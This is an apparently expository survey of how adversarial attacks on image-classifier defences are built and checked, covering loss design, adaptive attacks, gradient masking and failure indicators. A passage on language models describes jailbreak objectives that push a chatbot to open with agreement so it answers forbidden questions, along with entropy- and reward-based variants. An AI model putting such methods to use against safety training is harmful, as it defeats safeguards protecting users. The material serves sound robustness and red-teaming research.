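Carlini and Wagner's results give an idea of how much the penalty helped. They compared their L-infinity attack with iterative gradient sign, a forerunner of PGD that has no random start, and searched for the smallest budget at which the simpler attack succeeded. Both attacks reached the target class every time. The table gives the average L-infinity change on a scale from 0 to 1.

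| Images and target class | Distance penalty | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random target | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The simpler attack needed changes 8% to 21% larger in five of the six rows and smaller ones in the sixth. It was also about ten times faster. Carlini's later estimate that PGD gets 99% of the way is generous when measured by distance, but more reasonable for judging whether a defence works at all.

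PGD does not find the smallest successful change for each image. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it are 3, 6, 9 and 12 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its robust accuracy on these images is then 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10. An evaluator who knows the four distances can work out all these figures. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points to this as an advantage of attacks that look for the smallest change. A PGD run at 8 shows only that two images fail and two survive, and any other budget needs another run.

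But the attacker can recover the distances without returning to the penalty, by running a fixed-budget attack several times and searching for the smallest budget that works. With this search, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 97.5% for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, while Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 62.5% and was among the worst. The limit of 2,000 passes disadvantaged the older attack, which normally uses thousands of steps for each value of c, so its score reflects how much computation it needs more than what it could find with unlimited time. For L2 attacks, the top method on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was DDN, which adjusts the budget during a single run and also has no penalty weight.

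### Three defences that fell to simple losses

Tramèr and colleagues describe the attempts that led to each of their attacks, including some that failed, so their cases show how the rule works in practice. The most complicated of the defences discussed here was a generative classifier by Li and colleagues. It considers each class in turn and asks how well that class would explain the image. For each class, one network produces a distribution of hidden codes. The defence draws ten random codes from it, and two other networks try to reconstruct the image and the label from each code. Every code then receives a score with four terms:

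score = − image reconstruction error − label error + log prior − log posterior

The last two terms measure how likely the code is in general and how likely it is given this image and class. The defence combines the ten scores into the logit for the class, and a separate detector rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. Standard attacks had failed against this combination.

Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the four terms were unlikely to matter equally. They computed each term for the correct class and for other classes, and found that only the label error differed much. The remaining three terms were nearly the same for every class and so barely affected the answer, but an attack on the whole score has to work through them as well. Tramèr's group ran ordinary PGD on the label error of the correct class alone, using 100 random codes instead of ten to steady the gradient. Accuracy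 fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. (The model also made occasional random errors on unaltered images, which is a separate weakness.)

This attack ignored the detector, yet the detector caught only 20% of the altered MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Tramèr's group first tried to evade it more reliably by minimising the detector's statistic, but this was slow and didn't work. They later noticed that the CIFAR-10 defence first passes every image through a fixed, pre-trained network. They altered each image until this network's output matched its output for a clean image of another class, so the rest of the defence responded as it would to that clean image. This attack succeeded every time and was simpler than their earlier attempts, and they admit they had overlooked it.

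The second defence, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks, one at full numerical precision and two that round their weights and internal values to a few bits. A vote has no useful gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and used the cross-entropy of the average, which they call the simplest loss they could imagine. They ran 100 steps of PGD on this loss.

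The attackers knew that their loss, which averaged the networks' probabilities, was not consistent, meaning that a higher loss need not make a stronger attack. Suppose two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the third gives it 0.05, for an average of 0.38. In a two-class problem, the averaged model is then wrong, but the majority vote is still right. The attackers tested this loss before spending time on a better one. It cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of about 8/255, whereas EMPIR's developers had reported 13.5% at a budget three times as large. The adversarial examples fooled the actual vote, so the flaw in the loss could not invalidate them. The flaw might explain the remaining 1.5%, and it would have been the obvious thing to fix if the attack had left accuracy at 30%.

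The third case is a detector for speech recognition by Yang and colleagues. It transcribes a whole recording and then only the first part of it, and raises an alarm if the second transcript doesn't match the beginning of the first. In its hardest version, the length of the first part is random. An attacker who wants the system to hear a chosen sentence has to make the full recording produce that sentence and the shortened recording produce its beginning. The detector's developers had tried almost exactly this, minimising

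size of change + λ · (loss on the full recording + loss on the first part)

Their attack often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues took this as proof of a mistake somewhere, since an unlimited attacker can always drown out the original audio. They suspected the single weight λ and would have expected a separate weight for each loss. They wrote their own version, which summed the two losses without adding weights, replaced the distance term with a limit that they tightened after each success, and attacked three lengths of the first part at once. It produced the chosen sentence and fooled the detector 100% of the time. The median change was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the same system without the detector.

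If they had added the second weight straight away, they would probably have credited it with the success. Starting without it showed them that it wasn't needed. They never found out why the original attack failed, because its code was not public, but they guess that there was a bug in the complicated program it was built on. The two losses were nearly the same, so this case is better evidence for simple, freshly written code than for a simple loss.

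### Where the argument is weaker

All three cases come from a group that prefers simple attacks and did not build equally careful complicated ones for comparison. The group's skill at finding the weak part of a defence may explain the attacks' success as much as the simple losses do. Its attack on the generative classifier's label error can be stated in one line, but the group had to measure all four terms first.

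A simple loss can also be a poor measure of what the attacker wants. To make a chatbot answer a forbidden question, an attacker could maximise the probability of the exact answer, but they would need to know that answer already. They could also push the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusing, but Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that this is too complicated to try first. He and his collaborators chose a simpler objective, which was to make the model begin its reply with about ten words of agreement. This works because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to answer. Some defences stop agreement from leading to an answer. If a model agrees and then refuses, the loss can reach an excellent value while the attack fails, and more steps of the same attack won't help.

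Carlini's argument also depends on what the evaluation is for. In the same interview he said that going from 95% to 98% attack success is nice but not really necessary, because a defence mostly either works or doesn't. This is reasonable for the three defences above, but less so for a model that already resists attacks on nearly every input. If measured robust accuracy is 99% and a better attack would have found 97%, the model fails on at least three times as many inputs as the evaluation found.

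Small differences also matter for rankings, so a default loss and default settings may not be good enough there. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) argues that many attacks overestimate robustness because they fix the loss and settings in advance. Its method adjusts the loss, the optimiser and the step sizes, and it found smaller adversarial changes on the 12 robust models tested.

A better loss may not be the most important improvement to a ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the robust accuracy of 30 defences across a range of budgets. As the L2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some of these models were trained against a different norm, which makes large moves more likely. Even so, an evaluator who gains half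 a point from a more elaborate loss at a budget of 8/255 may be refining an order that would change at 6/255. For ranking defences, the per-image distances that PGD does not provide are worth the extra computation.

Scionis and colleagues also combined several attacks and compared the combination with AutoAttack. On the 13 held-out defences, the largest gain in optimality under L-infinity was just under one percentage point, and AutoAttack remained slightly better on three defences. Under L2, the gains reached almost five points. They estimated AutoAttack's curve by interpolating linearly between ten budgets, which may account for part of the difference.

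It is less clear whether the final attack should be simple too. Tramèr and colleagues think so, as long as it overcomes whatever stops gradient descent from working. One of the thirteen defences they attacked kept some robust accuracy after their best attack, and they gave the attack's simplicity as one reason to believe that this accuracy couldn't be lowered much further. A simple attack leaves less room for bugs and for wasting the budget on unnecessary goals. That reasoning applies only to the images that survive, because an adversarial example proves that the defence fails on an image however complex the attack that found it.

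An evaluator can run the simple attack first, then run a more elaborate one only on the inputs that the simple attack failed to break. A bug in the second attack then wastes computing time but cannot raise the measured robust accuracy. If the elaborate attack replaces the simple one, the same bug can make a weak defence look strong.

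## Fitting the loss to a particular defence

Cross-entropy and margin loss measure how close a classifier is to a wrong answer. Many defences also do other things, such as rejecting suspicious images, so an image that fools the classifier may still not get past the defence. If robust accuracy stays high under attacks that use these simple losses, the evaluator has to check whether the losses measure success against the complete defence.

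### Consistency and ease of optimisation

A loss is consistent with a defence if a better value always means a stronger attack on the complete defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses. They consider this a deeper problem than poor gradients, because an inconsistent loss can make an attack fail even with a perfect optimiser.

A loss can be consistent and still hard to optimise. For example, a loss that equals 1 when the defence gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise is consistent, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't make progress. Margin loss is easy to increase, but it is inconsistent against a classifier with a detector, because its highest values may belong to images that the detector rejects. More steps won't fix this and may move the search further towards those images.

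An inconsistent loss can still work, as it did against EMPIR's majority vote, but if it fails, the failure says little about the defence.

### From the decision rule to a loss

An evaluator can derive a loss from the defence in four steps:

1. Write down the complete rule that turns an input into an answer, including any rejection. The code is often a better guide to this than the theory behind the defence.
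2. State what must be true of an altered image for the attack to succeed.
3. Turn these conditions into one quantity that is positive exactly when they all hold.
4. Check the quantity on imagined extreme inputs.

Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector that rejects an image when its score D is above zero. The attack succeeds if the margin M is positive and D is negative. Maximising the smaller of M and −D is better than maximising their sum, M − D, because the smaller is positive only when both conditions hold. The sum can be positive when only one does. For an image with M = 50 and D = 10, M − D is 40, although the detector rejects the image. For another with M = −5 and D = −20, it is 15, although the classifier still gets the image right. The smaller of M and −D is −10 for the first image and −5 for the second.

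This quantity can be awkward to optimise, since a step that improves one condition may undo the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner instead folded the detector into the classifier as an extra class, with the logit

z_extra = (D + 1) · max zᵢ

If D is positive, the extra class scores higher than every ordinary class, so the combined network classifies the image as adversarial. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on this network as if it were a plain classifier, and it succeeded every time against a detector for handwritten digits. The formula assumes that the largest ordinary logit is positive. If all the ordinary logits are negative, multiplying by D + 1 lowers the extra class's logit instead of raising it, so a rejected image is treated as accepted.

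### Asymmetrical adversarial training

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) proposed a defence with one detector per class. The dog detector, for example, is trained to give high scores to ordinary pictures of dogs and low scores to pictures of anything else, even after an attacker has altered them to raise the score. In the integrated version of the defence, an ordinary classifier chooses a class k, and the defence accepts the answer only if the score hₖ from that class's detector reaches a threshold. The generative version has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below the threshold.

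To defeat the integrated version, an attacker has to make the classifier choose a wrong class and then satisfy the detector for that same class. Yin and colleagues attacked it in two stages. Their loss first increased the margin until the classifier was wrong, then increased the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the second stage as raising all of these detectors, but the formula raises only the highest.)

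The defence checks the detector for the predicted class, which may not be the highest-scoring one. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "dog". The dog detector gives the image −6 and the truck detector gives it −1, so the loss pushes up the truck score. A perfect optimiser might raise that score to 8, but if the classifier still predicts "dog" and the dog detector still gives −6, the defence rejects the image.

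Yin and colleagues first tried a version of Carlini and Wagner's extra class but abandoned it because the search got stuck. The largest wrong-class logit kept flipping between positive and negative while the detector scores stayed very low. They treated this as an optimisation problem, but the sign error in the formula is a likely cause, because it meant the attack could reach a good loss value by pushing all the logits below zero, without fooling any detector.

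Tramèr and colleagues considered raising the detector score of whichever class the classifier currently predicts. This is the right detector, but the prediction may change during the attack and waste the earlier steps. They therefore fixed a target class t in advance:

- while z_t − max_{i≠t} zᵢ is below a small constant, increase it;
- once it reaches the constant, increase h_t.

They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. (For a defence that can reject images, Yin and colleagues count a rejected adversarial image as correctly handled, so robust accuracy means little without the share of clean images rejected.)

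Against the generative version, Yin and colleagues maximised the highest wrong-class detector score. An attack can do this by raising all ten scores equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. They also tried the margin between the detectors' scores, but found it less effective. That loss ignores the threshold, so a wrong class can lead while every score is still below it. Tramèr and colleagues used a targeted loss that accounts for both the ranking and the threshold, because it raises h_t above the other scores and then keeps raising it. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

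The new attacks also used 900 steps per image, compared with 20 in Yin's CIFAR-10 classification tests. The extra steps probably explain little of the drop. When Yin and colleagues attacked a single detector with 500 steps instead of 20, the probability that it scored a random clean image of its class above a random altered image of another class fell only from 0.922 to 0.920. But Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss in two ways at once, by aiming at the right detector and by attacking one class at a time.

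### Multi-targeted attacks

Attacking each wrong class separately also helps against ordinary classifiers, where margin loss is already consistent. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) named this a multi-targeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each run increases z_t − z_y for one wrong class t, and the attack succeeds if any run causes a misclassification.

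They explain the advantage with an input that is a single number and a model with three classes. Moving the number to the right raises the first wrong class's score, but never above the correct class's. Moving it to the left raises the second wrong class's score, which overtakes the correct class's near the edge of the budget. An attack using margin loss raises the score of whichever wrong class is higher at the starting point, so a run that starts in the right half of the range moves to the right-hand edge and fails. With two random starts, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. A run aimed at the second class always moves left and succeeds.

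The example generalises to any model whose logits are linear within the budget. Each wrong class's lead over the correct class is then linear too, so gradient steps that maximise one lead can't get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. The margin is the largest of these leads and may have several peaks. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for such models, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack if the set of allowed changes is convex, as it is for L-infinity and L2 budgets. In a million random linear models with three classes, two runs with the margin loss succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an attack was possible, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could win.

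Real networks are only roughly linear, and the gains are smaller. The table compares robust accuracy for the same total number of gradient steps.

| Model | Tuned ordinary PGD | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The multi-targeted attack did slightly worse on the digit model, which is far from linear near its test images. Adding random starts seems to matter more there than the choice of loss.

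With 1,000 classes, a full multi-targeted attack needs 999 runs, but the attacker can limit the targets to the most likely wrong classes. Targeting two classes was enough to beat ordinary PGD on all three ImageNet models tested. Under ordinary PGD, a model with "denoising" layers had looked more robust than a standard one, but under the multi-targeted attack the two were about equally robust.

These gains are much smaller than the 18 and 19 points that Tramèr and colleagues achieved against Yin's defence. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched between cross-entropy and either margin loss or DLR during a run, which lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers by only 1.05 and 1.39 points on average. Most of the improvement against Yin's defence therefore probably came from aiming at the right detector.

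### The Max-Mahalanobis defence

It is harder to identify what made the difference for the Max-Mahalanobis defence, which *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed. The network converts an image into a list of features, g(x), and training pulls the features of each class towards a fixed centre, μ. The defence then chooses the class with the nearest centre.

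An attacker can treat the negative distances as logits and apply cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With gaps this large, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, so they divided the logits by a large constant. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%, which suggested that the scale of the logits was only part of the problem.

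They then dropped softmax and attacked the distance directly, minimising

‖g(x′) − μ_t‖²

for each wrong class t in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of about 8/255.

Pang and colleagues, who developed the defence, had already reported attacks on the distances, although Tramèr and colleagues present this as the adaptive attack they had not tried. Pushing the features away from the correct centre left 24.8% accuracy after 50 steps at 8/255, and pulling them towards a target centre left 26.6%. The second attack uses the same loss that later brought accuracy below 0.5%, so the loss alone can't explain the difference.

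The number of targets is a likely explanation. Pang and colleagues appear to have used one target class per image, while Tramèr's group tried all nine. If an attack on one target fails on 26.6% of images, and failures on different targets were independent, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Failures on the same image are surely correlated, but there could still be very few images on which all nine attempts fail. Neither group tested this explanation, and a difference in the code could also be responsible.

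The distance losses are not fully consistent either. Features can move away from the correct centre in a direction that takes them equally far from all the others, which improves the untargeted loss without changing the answer. The targeted loss guarantees success at a distance of zero, but not before. Features at a distance of 8 from the target centre and 7 from the correct one still give the right answer, while features at 9 and 10 give a wrong one, despite their worse loss. Subtracting the two squared distances solves this:

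‖g(x′) − μ_y‖² − ‖g(x′) − μ_t‖²

This is positive exactly when the features are closer to the target centre than to the correct one. If the logits are negative squared distances, it is also the difference between two logits, so margin loss would have been a natural second attempt. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to find out whether PGD with margin loss could bring the accuracy to zero.

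### Matching a clean image

For some detectors, no single score needs to be high or low. "The Odds are Odd", a defence by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. It assumes that noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. For the predicted class and each other class, it computes

(lead of the predicted class without noise) − (average lead with noise)

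and rejects the image if the result is too large.

The usual attacks fail because noise changes the lead of their images more than it changes the lead of an ordinary image. Suppose an ordinary image has a lead of 10 without noise and 9 with it, a difference of 1. PGD keeps increasing the lead, so its image might have 40 without noise and 15 with it. The predicted class stays the same, but the difference of 25 makes the image detectable. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary. Its lead might be 0.5 without noise and −6 with it, a difference of 6.5, because noise tends to push the image back into its original class.

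Roth and colleagues had also tested an attack that averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image. Averaging makes the altered image more stable under noise, but it doesn't stop the lead without noise from becoming abnormally large. To pass the test, an adversarial image has to be about as stable under noise as an ordinary one, and the model has to be about as confident in classifying it.

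Tramèr and colleagues met these conditions by copying an ordinary image. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

If the loss reaches zero, the altered image has exactly the same logits as the clean image it is matched to. The classifier then gives the wrong answer with normal confidence. This attack always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the altered images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Matching the logits of noisy copies as well reduced detection to zero, below the rate at which the defence rejects ordinary images.

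*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) describes a similar attack, developed independently. It matches the average logits of a class instead of those of a single image, with separate averages for clean and noisy images. The table shows how many attacks the defence detected when its threshold was set to reject 5% of ordinary images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1.

| Noise level | Margin loss | Margin loss averaged over noise | Logit matching |
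|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to margin loss, because Hosseini and colleagues kept increasing the target's lead until it reached 50, which makes abnormal confidence more likely. They also trained a new detector on images made by logit matching, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attack adapted to the new detector cut the detection rate to 1.7%.

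Logit matching is a special case of feature matching, which Sabour and colleagues introduced. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who chooses any layer of the network and makes its output for the altered image resemble its output for a target image. The attacker doesn't need to know which statistic a detector uses, as long as the detector computes it from that layer's output. Matching that output isn't enough when random noise is added to the input, which is why the noisy copies needed matching too. Tramèr and colleagues also used feature matching against the CIFAR-10 version of the generative classifier.

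The drawback of matching logits is that a match on CIFAR-10 fixes all ten, while an error needs only one wrong logit to exceed the correct one. Matching may therefore use up the perturbation budget on models that resist attack. Other researchers had found it hard to match logits on adversarially trained models, so Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack would probably fail if the same detector protected such a model.

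Some conditions have no useful formula. A defence by Hu and colleagues rejects an image if noise changes its prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its class. Counting steps gives no gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues made a very confident adversarial image and searched the straight line between it and the original. If a point passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original. If it was close enough to the boundary but failed the noise test, they moved towards the adversarial image. They often found a point that passed both tests without including the step count in a loss.

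### Proxy objectives for language models

Attackers of language models have trouble with the second and third steps of the procedure because there is no formula for harmfulness. They usually optimize for a response that opens agreeably, which is only a proxy for a harmful answer.

Even if a model agrees and doesn't then refuse, its reply may be harmless. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes replies that repeat the requested opening and then continue harmlessly, for example by writing safe code under a dangerous name.

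The proxy can also miss harmful replies that begin differently. A fixed opening may not suit the way a model normally writes, in which case the attack optimises for wording that is irrelevant to the goal. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), attacks with the usual objective tended to make models recite the target opening word for word. An objective based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, produced harmful answers closer to the model's normal style.

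*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed opening with an objective that depends on the meaning of the replies the attacked model is likely to give. With the same optimiser, this roughly doubled the attack success rate on safety-tuned versions of two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The paper also predicts that developers will concentrate on blocking agreeable openings, because so many attacks use them. A model could then score better on tests that rely on those openings without becoming equally resistant to other attacks.

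An objective based on meaning still needs a judge of harmfulness, often another language model. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the attack can end up producing more such replies, and the loss is inconsistent again. It is therefore safer to count successes with a different judge from the one that guided the attack, and to have people read a sample of the replies.

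## Tests that show whether an attack is working

An attack can fail even when its loss fits the defence. The evaluator can't compare the attack's result with the true robust accuracy, but can compare it with the results of other attacks. An attacker who gains an option, such as a larger budget or access to gradients, can ignore it, so an attack with more options should never do worse than one with fewer. If it does, it is missing adversarial examples.

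*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes five warning signs that follow from this reasoning, and Carlini and colleagues later wrote a longer checklist based on them. The seven tests below come from these two papers, starting with those that need only one attack.

### The checklist

1. Remove the limit on the size of the change. Accuracy should fall to 0%, because the attacker could simply replace the picture with one of another class. It should be near guessing well before that. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so a ten-class model gives them all one answer and gets about 10% right. If accuracy stays higher, the search is stuck or the code has a bug.
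2. Increase the budget in stages and plot the accuracy. It should fall, since every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. A long flat stretch well above zero suggests that the attack has no useful direction to follow. A rise means that the attack at the larger budget missed something. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked models that read votes, saw Auto-PGD's results move up and down in this way on one model.
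3. Plot the loss at every step for a few images. It should mostly rise. Zigzags suggest that the steps are too large, and a line that is flat from the start suggests zero gradients. If the loss reaches an extreme value while the defence still gives the right answer, the loss is probably inconsistent with the defence.
4. Double the number of steps, then add random restarts. Both should soon stop lowering the accuracy. If they don't, the attack hasn't finished and needs a longer run. Ten restarts are usually enough, but Carlini and colleagues mention cases that needed a million steps.
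5. Compare PGD with single-step FGSM. PGD should win because it can correct its direction along the way. If FGSM wins, PGD has probably stopped at a minor peak of the loss.
6. Compare the white-box attack with attacks that don't use the model's gradients, such as query-only attacks, adversarial examples made on another model, and random noise (at least 10,000 random changes per image). The white-box attack should win, because an attacker with full access can do all of these too. If it loses, the gradients are probably misleading.
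7. Compare the adaptive attack with a standard one that ignores the defence. The adaptive attack should win, because knowing the defence doesn't stop anyone from running the standard attack. If it loses, the fault probably lies in the parts added for the defence.

The sixth test revealed a weak attack on thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Its developers measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack was therefore missing adversarial examples, and a better white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30%.

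Averages can hide such a violation. Suppose PGD leaves 40 of 100 images correctly classified and a query-only attack leaves 55. PGD is stronger on average, as expected, but the query-only attack might still break eight of the 40 images that survived PGD. Robust accuracy would then be at most 32%, and the gradients on those eight images would be worth checking. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image.

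Two recent defence papers draw similar conclusions from opposite results on the fourth test. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 52.23% robust accuracy after 40 steps of PGD, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000, and cites this levelling-off as evidence against gradient problems. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports accuracy that keeps falling between 10 and 100 steps, and cites the fall as evidence of informative gradients. The *MemLoss* figures show that the attack had converged, but an attack with zero gradients also levels off, at its first step. In the second paper, the attack was still making progress, so it may have been stopped too early.

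The 2026 paper also reports 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, a query-only method, and 76.63% under a white-box version of AutoAttack for random defences. It says accuracy should be lower under the white-box attack when gradients are informative. But its model has random components, and Carlini and colleagues warn that randomness makes query-only attacks fail as well. The white-box attack could therefore lower accuracy more than Square Attack even if the gradients were badly masked.

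A smoothly rising loss is also weaker evidence of a working attack than it looks, though the latest experiment on this point is less striking than it first appears. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared two adversarially trained clothing classifiers and found that their loss curves were nearly the same, even though their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8% and 68%. But the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies were 73% and 75%, so similar curves are no surprise.

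### Gradient masking and its three forms

Several of these tests look for gradient masking, in which gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Masking can arise during training. A network trained on FGSM examples, for instance, may develop gradients that point in unhelpful directions near each image. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three forms of it. Of the defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, they examined nine that had no mathematical guarantees and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

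Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or because rounding destroys it. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a colour value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change in the colour usually leaves this string as it was, so the derivative is zero. The repair is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence exactly as it is to get its answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation for the broken step when computing the gradient. If a defence cleans an image and returns something close to the original, the approximation can be the identity function, as if the cleaning did nothing:

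∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier. The forward pass must use the real g. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked much less well or not at all.

Defences that make random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. Each gradient is computed from one random draw, and the gradient from the next draw may point in a different direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. The developers of one random-resizing defence measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to run such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

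Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence processes the image through a long loop before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass, so a factor of 0.8 over 100 passes shrinks it to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size, and a factor of 1.2 makes it about 80 million times larger. The attacker can avoid this by searching over a different variable z and building the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the loop leaves its images unchanged. The attacker can then skip the loop and use the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

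This last repair has less evidence behind it than the other two. Athalye and colleagues tried it on Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial digits that a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged, but the real defence altered them. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, the other defence of this kind, and reduced its accuracy to 9%.

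An evaluator can also check the gradient directly. For a small distance η and a direction v of length 1, the two sides of

v · ∇ₓL(x, y) ≈ [L(x + ηv, y) − L(x − ηv, y)] / 2η

should nearly agree. The left side is the slope that the gradient predicts and the right side is the slope that the model actually shows. *DRIFT* (2025) made this comparison for an ImageNet defence in ten random directions per image. The median length of the gradient was 1.67, and the mismatches were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, which the paper takes as a sign of informative gradients.

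Using a random direction weakens this check. An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With a gradient of length 1.67, the typical slope along such a direction is only about 0.004. If the reported mismatches are absolute differences, they are as large as the slope. Measuring the slope along the gradient would give a clearer test, because it should equal the gradient's length, 1.67.

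### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of these checks into measurements that a program can make while an attack runs.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
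| Silent success | The final image fails, although an earlier one in the same run fooled the model | Keep the best image from the whole run |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack, but not the real defence | Include the missing parts of the defence in the attack |
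| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The first two tests need only ten images. The evaluator runs them before the attack, because a full run is pointless if the gradients are unusable. After the run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on ten images as the last test.

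The 10% threshold for unstable predictions separates two defences from the other models by a wide margin. The average change in the loss was 41% for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, and 100%, the maximum, for a defence that transforms its input at random. It was about 3% or less for every other model.

PGD can fool the model at step 30 and move back to a correctly classified image by step 50. Four of the most popular attack libraries returned the image from the last step and so reported a failure. This fault, called silent success, was a new finding. Libraries can also have cruder faults. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) mentions attacks that crash because of a mistake in the numbering of the labels.

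In a ten-step attack, the indicator for incomplete optimisation goes off whenever the loss has improved at all, because the last ten steps, which it checks, are the whole attack. It went off on all 100 images in a ten-step attack on a defence called Ensemble Diversity. The warning was still justified, since increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then applied the fixes.

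| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original robust accuracy | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
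| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The attacks triggered no indicators in two evaluations considered sound, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All measured 9% robust accuracy but still triggered two indicators, so the true figure may be lower.

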